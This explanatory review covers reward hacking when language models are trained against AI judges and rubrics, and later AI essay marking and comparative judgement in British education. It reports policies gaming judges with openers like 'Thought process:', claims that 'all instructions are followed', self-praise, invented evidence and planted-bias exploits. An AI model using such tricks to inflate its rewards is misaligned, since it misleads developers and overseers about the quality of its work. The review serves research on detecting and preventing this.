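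Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal with AI judges used to train story-writing models. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, and others just named the winner. The reasoning judges were more accurate on pairs of human stories, but in seven of eight matched settings, training with the judges that didn't reason produced a model whose best stories were rated higher. Training one judge for longer raised its accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3% but made it less effective for training a writing model.

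A likely reason is that the accuracy test used stories by people, while in training the judge compares stories by the model being trained, which change as it learns. Raychev and colleagues did not establish this, and they trained the two kinds of judge differently. They also measured story quality with a larger AI judge that had learned from Reddit votes and gave its verdicts without reasoning. When they asked a different AI judge to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the supposedly better method only 42 times.

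A policy could also earn high ratings while writing stories with little variety. In one setting, 94% of a policy's stories began with the same line when its rating was highest.

### Repairs during training

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes a policy that gamed a small judge with very long replies and needless repetition of what the other speaker had said. A reward based on length, the obvious remedy, led to other tricks. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, but the researchers couldn't afford to train against it, so they didn't test whether a policy could learn to exploit that model's own weaknesses.

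An AI judge can also favor stories that are too short. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model with an AI judge that took off points for faults. A very short story could get an inflated score because it had fewer sentences that could contain mistakes. Rewarding good qualities such as a distinctive voice produced overwrought prose, and the team had to add a deduction for it. They also added one human-written story to each group of five by the model, so that it could learn from something better than its own work. In a blind comparison, people preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's.

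Another approach is to look for new tricks as they appear. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a policy against a reward model that had learned people's preferences between stories. The reward kept rising, but the policy's score on a separate creative-writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt asked for.

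In a second run, another language model read a sample of the policy's stories every five steps. When it noticed a habit that the reward model seemed to favour, it wrote a penalty for it, and a judge checked every new story for that habit. The benchmark score then peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. (The benchmark relies on an AI judge too, so these scores don't establish that human readers would agree.)

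Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself, this time in a counselling task. They added about 15,000 training pairs of replies that showed which habits not to reward. The policy then exploited mostly different habits, and quality rose and fell as before. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary test pairs hardly changed after the repair, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and did not reveal that the model could still be exploited.

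Human readers can correct a judge's standards as well as catch tricks. The AI company Reflection collected fresh human ratings every two weeks while it trained a large model called Beam. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that raters of early versions cared most about whether an answer covered everything the user had asked. As the answers improved, staying on the subject mattered more to them. A judge fitted to the early ratings would have kept rewarding coverage after readers had begun to want less of it.

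Reflection's first attempt at this training peaked early and then collapsed as the model exploited the judge. For the final version, the company used a stronger judge, gave the model better answers to compete with, and penalised length and habits such as unnecessary follow-up questions. Ratings then rose throughout training. The company's judge predicted that people would prefer Beam's answers to those of a competing model, GLM 5.2, 56.5% of the time, and they did so 56.3% of the time. A collapse is therefore avoidable, but because the company made several changes at once, it is hard to say which of them mattered.

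### Which flaw a policy exploits first

All these repairs came after a policy had begun to exploit its judge. Predicting such exploitation is easier to study in mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer the judge accepted is correct.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the model being trained stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:". The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, accepted these even though it had the correct answers to compare them with. On questions from a range of subjects, it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time. Zhao and colleagues retrained smaller judges with 20,000 examples of answers cut off after the first sentence and marked as wrong, after which the judges accepted almost none of the empty answers.

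A false-positive rate describes only the judge. A policy can't learn to exploit a flaw unless it sometimes produces the kind of answer that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore combine the two in what they call a flaw's exposure:

exposure = samples per step × share of samples with the flaw × false-positive rate

Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per training step. Flaw A occurs in 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Its exposure, the expected number of rewarded answers per step that contain the flaw, is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or 3.07. Flaw B occurs in 0.5% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so its exposure is 1.15. An audit of the judge alone would rank B as the worse flaw, but the policy is likely to exploit A first because A has the higher exposure.

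Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a small model (1.5 billion parameters) against seven judges on problems with whole-number answers. They looked for 14 known flaws, such as a lone "{" or an unsupported claim that the answer is correct. The model produced these by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so they mixed examples into its fine-tuning data at different rates.

The policy began to exploit a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of those runs, and was the one the policy produced most often in only 2.

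The examples of flaws made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, far more than real data would contain. Lyu and colleagues therefore did six more runs with just two flaws, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data. They chose each pair so that exposure predicted one flaw and either the false-positive rate or the policy's own habits predicted the other, and they recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs. In four other runs a rule blocked one of the flaws, and exposure correctly predicted the first flaw exploited in three of the four.

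Exposure also roughly predicts when a flaw will take off. In the main runs, a flaw took off after it had been rewarded a few hundred times, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the wait. No flaw with an exposure below 1.92 took off in these runs.

A flaw with low exposure at the start can still spread later. Once flaw A appears in nearly every answer, the judge accepts about 60% of the answers in a group on average. It accepts 90% of answers with flaw B, which is now above average, so flaw B can take over if the policy still produces it occasionally. In three of the six runs with two flaws, the second had replaced the first by the end of training.

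Ordinary accuracy was again a poor guide to whether a judge would be gamed. One judge that was right about 98% of the time was gamed in all three of its runs on hard problems, while the 93% accurate model it was built from was gamed in only one. Newer judges also differ considerably. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted a lone "{" on 85% of problems, but Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of the 14 flaws on at most 1.5%.

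### Why only hard prompts led to exploitation

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main runs, all of which used hard problems that the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. With easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times, no flaw became widely exploited, even at an exposure as high as 9.4.

The arithmetic of GRPO helps to explain this. Suppose the policy writes seven honest but wrong answers and one exploit for a hard problem, and the judge accepts only the exploit. The exploit's advantage is about 2.5. On an easy problem, the judge might accept five correct answers and the exploit. Each of the six has an advantage of about 0.5, and the five correct answers train the policy to solve the problem. In the study, an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

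Rejected exploits also affect training. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of all answers to hard problems and 65% of those to easy ones. Training would therefore encourage Flaw A, with its 60% acceptance rate, on hard problems, where it would do far better than the average answer, and discourage it on easy ones, where it would do slightly worse.

Lyu and colleagues note that their hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Leaving out hard problems as a precaution would also often remove the ones a model could learn most from.

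### From mathematics to writing

No one has tested whether exposure can predict reward hacking in writing. The study used one small model, mathematics problems and flaws that the researchers had planted. Unlike a mathematics problem, a story has no correct answer, and a judge may give it 6 or 7 points rather than accept or reject it.

A writing team could still adapt the method. It could take a few thousand texts from the starting policy, count how often habits such as self-praise at the end appear, and have the judge score each text with and without the habit. The extra points the judge gives for a habit would replace the false-positive rate. The most worrying habits would be those that are both common and well rewarded.

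Reflection has done something similar for Beam's conversations. Before training, it measured how common a behaviour was and how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. It used these measurements to predict whether the behaviour would spread or die out under different reward functions, then changed the rewards to discourage unnecessary formatting and templated answers. A related formula predicted how much rewards would rise, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs. These results suggest that auditing rewards before training is practical for ordinary prose, though predicting the reward doesn't show how good readers will find the text.

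Writing may also have its own version of the hard prompt. Suppose seven drafts of a story each score 6.0 and an eighth, with a paragraph of self-praise, scores 6.2. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the eighth draft gets an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if it had scored 10. When honest drafts are hard to tell apart, a trick that adds only a fifth of a point can dominate what the policy learns. Leaving out the division would reduce this effect but would not always prevent gaming. Baldo and colleagues left it out, and their policy still exploited the reward model.

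An audit can also miss habits that are rare before training. In Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Their policy wrote 512 replies per step, so a habit that appeared in one reply in 1,000 would turn up about 100 times over 200 steps. A tester who read 100 replies beforehand would probably not see it. Few testers would have thought to count the word "galactic" either, although anyone who read a dozen of the finished model's stories would have noticed it.

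## Rubrics used as training rewards

A judge that gives only an overall score doesn't show which qualities earned it, so many developers give the judge a rubric. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria the text meets. Developers can then see what earns points, but the model being trained can learn to earn them without writing well.

### The starting point

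Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, developed this method at the data company Scale AI. They had OpenAI models write a separate rubric for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, usually working from a reference answer. Each rubric had 7 to 20 items. A sample rubric, about a patient with severe acidosis, asks for the right formula, a safe dose and a reason for not correcting the whole imbalance at once. Essential items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. "Pitfall" items, which a response meets by avoiding a mistake, had a weight of 0.9. The reward is

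reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met)/(sum of all the weights)

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a holistic version, in which the judge reads the rubric but gives a single score from 1 to 10. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table shows results on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a test of health advice that uses criteria written by doctors.

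| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Single score, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Single score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Holistic score, AI-written rubric without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Holistic score, AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Holistic score, human-written rubric | 34.8% |

In the main experiments, the holistic version beat a judge without a rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. It also did somewhat better than the weighted checklist. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

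Removing the pitfall items made no difference to the score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a language model cannot easily predict which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls it writes are often irrelevant.

### A worked example

Suppose a rubric for a persuasive essay gives 3 points for a clear thesis, 3 for two pieces of evidence, 2 for answering a counterargument and 2 for vivid language. Essay A meets all four criteria with invented evidence and scores 10 out of 10. Essay B uses real evidence and meets every criterion except vivid language, so it scores 8. The grader has applied the rubric correctly, because the rubric has no criterion for whether evidence is real. Training on these scores will favour essays like A.

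The table shows three ways to change this, assuming that the judge notices the invention.

| Scoring rule | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted share | 10/10 = 1.00 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| No reward if any evidence is invented | 0 | 0.80 |
| Penalty item worth 3 points | 10/13 = 0.77 | 11/13 = 0.85 |
| Direct comparison of A and B | 0 (loses) | 1 (wins) |

A required condition is the strictest of these rules, but it depends on the judge spotting invented evidence. If the judge catches fewer than one in five inventions, A's average reward is above 0.80 and inventing evidence still increases the reward. Training then pushes the policy towards inventions that nobody can check, such as a conversation with an unnamed neighbour. The condition can also stall GRPO training if every essay in a group gets 0.

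The penalty follows a formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). A text that avoids the fault earns the 3 points, and the maximum rises to 13. If the judge catches only half of all invented evidence, A's average reward is 11.5/13, or 0.88, which is again higher than B's. The penalty would have to exceed 4 points for B to score higher. But a blank page also contains no invented evidence, so it earns 3/13, and a larger penalty would increase the reward for saying little.

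In a direct comparison, essay B wins if the judge checks the evidence, but essay A probably wins on style if the judge doesn't. If every essay in a group contains invented evidence, the one with the most convincing inventions may get the highest reward.

### Judge errors and gaps in the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, tested whether higher rubric scores meant better answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three frontier models from different companies then checked the scores.

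At regular intervals, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the weighted share of these criteria that all three frontier models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both for training and for grading HealthBench answers, so their 31% gain may be inflated. At least some of the gain is probably real, because in the later study the model trained with GPT-4o-mini improved on HealthBench until step 200 and had lost only a quarter of that improvement by step 450. A lenient judge matters much less on GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed correct answers.

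The judges made three kinds of mistakes, each about a third of the total. A judge might accept part of a requirement as the whole, credit a point that the answer only implied, or accept something on the same general topic as the requirement. In the essay example, a judge making the first kind of mistake would give all 3 evidence points for one piece of evidence. GPT-OSS-120B made about a seventh as many mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, in nearly the same proportions.

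Missing criteria remained a problem even with an accurate judge. For the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered conciseness by 2.91, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

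Mahmoud and colleagues link this to what the rubrics reward. Items that ask for something to be present, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Items that required the judge to check whether a claim was true or a fault was absent carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence items that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other items that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. A model can satisfy an item about safety by adding a standard line about seeing a doctor.

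This evidence is correlational, since nobody retrained the model with different weights. The judges without a rubric were also AI models, and people might have preferred the longer answers. But AI judges have more often been found to overrate length than to underrate it, so their preference for the shorter originals is harder to dismiss.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without using a second judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this convergence stalled or reversed within 100 steps of the peak in the frontier models' scores, while the training reward kept rising.

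### Biases planted in a judge

In ordinary training, a judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted known biases. One judge scored each answer by its rubric, and a second added 0.5 to the reward if the answer had a single chosen feature. The feature was either certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise of the answer itself or a particular layout. The policy, Qwen3-4B, learned from the total reward, but the researchers could track the two parts separately.

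The researchers trained the model on health questions and on general instructions in eight runs, each with one bias. They dated the start of hacking to the step by which the total reward had diverged from the rubric score and the planted feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers.

| Task | Planted bias | Hacking began at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
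| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The other two runs, which rewarded blessings on instructions and layout on health questions, produced no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model produced these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, which would fit the exposure explanation from the mathematics experiments.

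The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 0.53 for self-praise means that the odds of finding it in a successful answer were about half those in an unsuccessful one. Learning to answer well therefore reduced self-praise at first, and the policy took longer to learn that self-praise raised its reward. Within each task, the feature began to rise later in runs with a lower ratio, though six runs are too few to establish a general rule.

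Once hacking began, the planted feature spread quickly in every run except the one where the feature was the layout. Even when told to use the layout, Qwen3-4B did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Gaming that started late did no less damage. Developers would have seen nothing wrong in the first 400 steps of training with the self-praise bias, but the trained model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 42.8 before any training.

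Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent to find when hacking began from the training log. The agent is given the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses which feature the policy is exploiting, counts how often that feature occurs and narrows down when the count began to rise sharply. The best version detected hacking in all six runs, and its estimate of the starting point was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the six, probably because self-praise in an answer looks odd only in comparison with earlier answers that lack it. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it doesn't measure the agent's false alarm rate.

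### Adding story criteria one at a time

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent hacking by changing the reward before the policy could exploit it. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories, with a frozen copy of the original model as the judge. The policy wrote eight stories per prompt. The judge compared them in pairs on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward for that criterion was the share of the other seven it beat.

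Training began with a single criterion, whether the story followed the prompt. Every 100 steps the researchers added another, such as plot, tension or dialogue, until there were 13. The newest criterion had half the weight, and the older ones split the rest equally. With four criteria, for example, the newest counted for 1/2 and the others for 1/6 each. A story that beat all seven stories it was compared with on the newest criterion, but none of them on the older three, would get 0.5, the average reward.

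The researchers chose the 100-step interval based on a test in which they trained models on one criterion for 200 steps. The stories kept getting better on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then fell.

Training on the whole rubric from the start, with ordinary scores instead of comparisons, made the stories more repetitive. On a measure of repeated word sequences, the original model scored 11.51, the model trained with plain rubric rewards 13.58 and the curriculum model 7.52. Some stories from the plain rubric run also contained stray non-English tokens, in one case in the middle of the first sentence. None of the rubric's 13 criteria mentions repetition or foreign text.

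The repetition scores cover only these three models, so they can't show whether the difference came from the comparisons or from the gradual addition of criteria. To separate the two, the table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model's stories to the original model's on FictionBench, a set of story prompts.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Whole rubric, ordinary scores | 57.5% |
| Whole rubric, comparisons | 69.6% |
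| Criteria added gradually, ordinary scores | 55.7% |
| Criteria added gradually, comparisons | 73.9% |

Comparisons account for most of the improvement in stories but added less on HealthBench. There, gradually adding criteria raised the gain over the original model from 8.3% to 13.4%, and comparisons raised it only to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues point out that a judge can fairly easily tell whether an answer lists all the side effects of a treatment, so seeing a second answer helps less than it does when judging whether a plot is clear, which is more a matter of degree.

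The order of the criteria seems not to matter much. The researchers arranged them from basic to advanced, but three random orders did as well or better on FictionBench.

Three professional annotators each read 500 pairs of stories and preferred the curriculum model's story to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than most experiments of this kind offer, but people did not compare the curriculum model with the plain rubric model. Only GPT-5.2 made that comparison, and it chose the curriculum model's stories 71.4% of the time. AI judges' verdicts also varied with how they were asked to judge. Claude 4.5 Opus chose the curriculum model's stories over the original model's in 59.2% of direct comparisons, yet gave them a slightly lower average rubric score (40.0 against 40.8).

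### Criteria written to prevent hacking

Some developers add items to the rubric to block tricks they have already seen. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes a version of Llama 4 Maverick that learned to write "all instructions are followed" at the end of its answers to sway the judge. In one case, a user asked for a dragon-themed birthday party invitation with only five exclamation points. The model wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation points and then rewrote it repeatedly.

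The researchers added two items to every rubric, one for whether the response was free of oddities such as long self-evaluations and one for whether it was complete, without a last sentence cut off. They report that this fully solved the problem in their experiments, and that the tricks came back when they removed the items. They support this with examples rather than counts.

Moonshot AI used a similar approach for its Kimi K2 model. Kimi's own page gives research reports as an example of work that a program can't simply mark right or wrong. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) explains that Moonshot first trained the model on preference data to make it a competent judge, then had it compare pairs of its own answers to such tasks against a set of rubrics. According to DigitalOcean, the rubrics included core values such as clarity, and rules against opening with praise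 and against justifying the answer. Both habits can make a judge favour an answer without making it more useful. They are also easy to recognise, so these rules are more dependable than a rule against invented evidence.

Blocking particular phrases doesn't remove the incentive to game the judge, so some researchers have changed how the judge awards points. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when it had left out the derivation or explanation. After 600 steps, all eight answers got full marks in 41.2% of groups, so the rubric scores could not be used to rank the answers in those groups. When the researchers regraded the answers, they made the judge quote the text that supported each mark. This exposes unsupported claims to have met the rubric, but essay A would still pass, because a judge can quote invented evidence as easily as real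 evidence.

*Eat Your Precision* (2026) comes closer to addressing that problem by scoring correctness and necessity as well as coverage of the rubric. A response loses marks for necessity if cutting parts of it would not weaken the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary programs to check criteria where possible, and handles repetition and language switching separately as critical violations. The check for language switching would probably have caught the foreign tokens in the stories.

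All these remedies require someone to know the fault in advance. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to find faults before training by simulating how a policy would game a rubric, and then repairs the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead removes a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the policy can't rely on the same criteria. Removing 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and raised the scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on one test and 7% on another. In Motwani and colleagues' story experiments, a version of this method raised the win rate from 57.5% to 65.7%. The method can't help with a fault that no criterion covers, because it only removes criteria.

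### Detailed or holistic

A detailed rubric lets developers trace a bad reward to the item that caused it, as Mahmoud and colleagues did for 53,447 wrongly credited items. Gunjal and colleagues also found that judges of various sizes all agreed better with human preferences when shown the rubric, and the smallest improved the most.

Motwani and colleagues argue mathematically for judging criteria separately. Suppose a holistic verdict gives equal weight to K criteria, and the texts compared are close in quality. The verdict then carries about 1/K² as much information about any one criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone. With 13 criteria, that is 1/169. A story with better dialogue may lose because of its plot, and the policy then receives no indication that the dialogue was good. Judging the 13 criteria separately takes 13 comparisons instead of one.

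When rubric items are scored separately, a policy can collect points from the easy ones. In the essay example, a text with no evidence still gets 7 out of 10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) therefore groups related criteria and gives the points only if all of them are met. *AdvancedIF* went further and gave a reward only for meeting the entire rubric. The model trained this way scored 58.1, compared with 53.6 with partial credit and 51.4 before training. But the test counted only responses that met every criterion, so it favoured the strict reward. Even so, partial credit did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, by 64.4 to 56.4.

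Grouping criteria has another drawback. The most common mistake in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, at 32.9% of all cases, was giving credit for a requirement with several parts when one part was missing. A judge that has to confirm five things at once has more chances to make that mistake, and a larger reward depends on its answer.

A holistic judge can penalize faults that the rubric doesn't list, which may be why Gunjal and colleagues got their best results from a judge that gave a single score with the rubric in view. But this method also brings back the judge's own tastes, including any preference for length or ornate nonsense, and the score doesn't show which of those tastes determined it.

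Developers can train on a detailed rubric and regularly have people, or at least different AI judges, compare the new texts with the old ones without seeing the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues discovered the fall in quality through such a comparison. The comparison results have to stay out of the reward, because a policy trained on them would start learning to please those judges too.

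## Rubric wording and paired comparison in British essay marking

British schools and universities testing AI markers choose between rubrics and comparisons, much as developers do when they train writing models. In two university studies from 2026, AI models marked essays out of 100, usually with a rubric. Many schools instead use a company whose AI judges only pick the better of two pieces of writing.

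### Twenty-seven ways to ask for a mark

In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues (2026) tested how much an AI marker's instructions affect its marks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 153 psychology essays by undergraduates at three British universities. The researchers wrote three versions of each of three parts of the prompt.

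| Part of the prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | No rubric | Short descriptions of the grade bands | Full rubric for the assignment |
| Calibration | None | How marks are usually distributed | The distribution, and a warning that language models bunch marks near the average |
| Scoring method | Give a mark directly | Assess substance, evidence and clarity separately, then give one mark | Choose a grade band, weigh the evidence for and against it, then give a mark within it |

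Combining them gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 prompts, and each model marked every essay with each one. Corsi and colleagues measured each prompt's error by squaring the differences between AI and human marks, averaging the squares and taking the square root. The result is a typical error in marks that gives extra weight to large differences.

The table shows the best and worst results at each university. The last column is the error from giving every essay the average mark without reading it.

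| University | Best result | Error | Worst result | Error | Average mark for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gemini: full rubric, distribution and warning, direct mark | 5.84 | Claude: no rubric, no calibration, direct mark | 10.94 | 6.95 |
| B | GPT: full rubric, no calibration, grade band first | 9.74 | Gemini: full rubric, distribution only, direct mark | 13.89 | 11.44 |
| C | Gemini: no rubric, distribution and warning, direct mark | 6.40 | Claude: no rubric, no calibration, three aspects separately | 10.19 | 7.02 |

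The prompts given to Gemini at universities A and B differed only in the warning about bunched marks, but the prompt at A gave the best result there and the prompt at B gave the worst. At all three universities, the worst combination gave worse results than ignoring the essays.

The part of the prompt that mattered most varied by model. The criteria explained 57% of the variation in Gemini's error from prompt to prompt, but had no significant effect on GPT or Claude. The scoring method explained 35% of the variation for GPT and 32% for Claude, and calibration explained another 24% for Claude. A fuller rubric did not always help Gemini, whose best result at university C came without any rubric.

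These differences are less certain than the percentages suggest. The 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 78% for Gemini's 57%, and from 8% to 60% for GPT's 35%. Each university supplied only about 50 essays, so chance might explain why a different prompt did best at each one. The best and worst results in each row also come from different models, so the prompt alone does not explain the gap between them. Corsi and colleagues set aside another 611 essays to check whether the best prompts work on new essays. Their advice that a university should test a prompt on its own essays before relying on it holds regardless, because success elsewhere is weak evidence that the prompt will work there.

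### Weak essays marked up, strong ones marked down

The 153 essays come from the collection of OPRAISE, a Cambridge-led project whose AI markers gave extra credit for length and varied vocabulary. In OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment*, the three models marked all 761 essays with the prompts that had worked best. Their combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of essays at Cambridge, 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

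Every model's marks were less spread out than the human marks. An essay with a human mark of 75 typically got several points less from the models, and one with a 50 got several more. OPRAISE expressed the spread of the AI marks as a fraction of the human spread, and the results ranged from 0.47 for Gemini at Cambridge to 0.82 for Claude at Nottingham. Averaging the three models' marks didn't help, since they all erred in the same direction.

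*Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (Kay, Rutherford and colleagues, 2026) found a more extreme version of this with older models. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant marked 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, and the researchers combined these marks into an overall mark. The human average was 66.1, and the AI average ranged from 3.6 marks lower to 7.3 higher, depending on the model and the prompt.

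These averages don't show the differences for individual students, whose overall AI marks differed from the human ones by between −24 and +21. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) mentions a 40-mark difference for an essay, but that was for a single criterion, organisation, where differences ranged from −37 to +40.

In Kay and colleagues' statistical model, each extra mark from a human was associated with only 0.038 extra marks from the AI. The predicted AI mark was about 66 for an essay that a human gave 50 and about 67 for one that a human gave 80.

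Some of this would happen with any second marker. Only one academic had marked each essay, and a mark of 80 from one person is probably somewhat generous, so another reader would on average give less. But this can hardly explain why the expected AI marks for a poor essay and an outstanding one were only a point apart. Bunching isn't the whole explanation either, because the AI marks did vary between essays, and GPT-4o gave the same essay nearly the same overall mark each time. The models seem to have consistently marked some essays above others, in an order that had little to do with the human marks.

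Examples of human marking helped only a little. Kay and colleagues gave the models human marks in some tests and added written feedback in others, but the AI averages stayed 2 to 5 marks too high. The averages were highest, and the marks most bunched, when a model had only the rubric and marked all the essays in one long chat. In such a chat, a student's mark might depend on which essays came earlier, though the researchers didn't test this.

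Some bunching of marks helps an uncertain marker keep its errors small. If AI and human marks correlate at 0.6, the squared error is lowest when the AI marks have 0.6 times the human spread. OPRAISE's team chose its prompts by that error, which favoured bunched marks. A university that wants to identify its best students needs a different test, such as counting how many essays with human marks above 70 also get AI marks above 70.

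### Would better rubric wording help?

Kay and colleagues suspect that rubrics contribute to bunching when neighbouring levels differ by a single word, such as "good", "excellent" or "outstanding". An experienced marker understands how these words apply to essays, but a language model may not connect them to anything in the essay. The researchers recommend describing each level by features that a marker can identify objectively.

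This is a reasonable guess, but they used one rubric throughout. Corsi and colleagues varied how much of a rubric the models saw, which also changed the amount of information in the prompt. A direct test would keep the rubric's levels and length fixed and replace only the vague words.

Clearer wording would also give students a clearer target. "Discusses at least six studies and explains how each supports the argument" is easier for both a model and a student to follow than "Outstanding use of evidence". But a student can add studies that barely matter to reach six, and will earn the points if the marker doesn't check the explanations carefully. Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, cite a similar worry that, in human marking, more detailed mark schemes may narrow teaching to whatever gains marks.

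### What a squeezed scale does to incentives

Suppose an AI marker halves the distance between each essay's deserved mark and 60. An essay worth 45 gets 52.5, one worth 60 still gets 60, and one worth 75 gets 67.5. In British degree classes, the weakest essay rises from a third to a lower second, and the best drops from a first to an upper second. An essay would have to be worth at least 80 to get a first.

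A student who has written an essay worth 60 and could make it worth 75 with another week's work now gains 7.5 marks from that week instead of 15. The student who hands in the essay worth 45 gets 7.5 marks for nothing. Passable work therefore pays better than before, and excellent work pays worse. (Improving the weak essay also earns only half as much, so the squeeze discourages effort at both ends.)

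A trick that raises the AI's mark directly still adds its full number of marks. If more varied vocabulary adds 3 marks regardless of quality, it raises the AI's mark as much as a real improvement of 6 marks would. The university could stretch the scale again by doubling each mark's distance from 60. This would restore the degree classes of honest essays, but it would also double the reward for the trick, from 3 marks to 6.

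OPRAISE's results suggest that students could find such tricks by trial and error. When Gemini and Claude re-marked 100 essays over five days, they gave the same mark at least 98% of the time. So a student with access to the same model and prompt could change one thing in a draft and see whether the mark changes. Many students already ask chatbots for feedback on their essays.

None of these three studies tested deliberate gaming. The students had written for human markers, and the AI marks didn't affect their grades. OPRAISE's link between vocabulary and AI marks is a correlation across finished essays, so it doesn't show how many marks a student would gain by swapping in rarer words.

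### Comparative judgement in schools

No More Marking, a British company, sells schools a method called comparative judgement, in which judges repeatedly decide which of two pieces of writing is better and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale. The psychologist Louis Thurstone developed the idea in the 1920s. The company used only human judges until 2025, when it added AI judges as an option, and it has since assessed about 500,000 pieces of writing with a mixture of the two.

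No More Marking's first trials with AI used ordinary marks. *Can you find the AI howler?* says that the AI often agreed with teachers but made some baffling mistakes. According to *Updates from our AI assessment projects*, the AI's marks correlated at only 0.5 with the same pupils' results on another assessment, while scores from human comparisons routinely reach 0.7 or more.

Most of the work is handwritten, so schools scan it and an AI model transcribes it. An AI judge then compares two pieces against a set of criteria and picks the better one. As a rule of thumb, *Judging GCSE English* (Wheadon, 2018) sets the number of comparisons at ten times the number of pieces. A year group of 120 pupils therefore needs 1,200 comparisons, and each piece appears in about 20 of them because every comparison involves two pieces.

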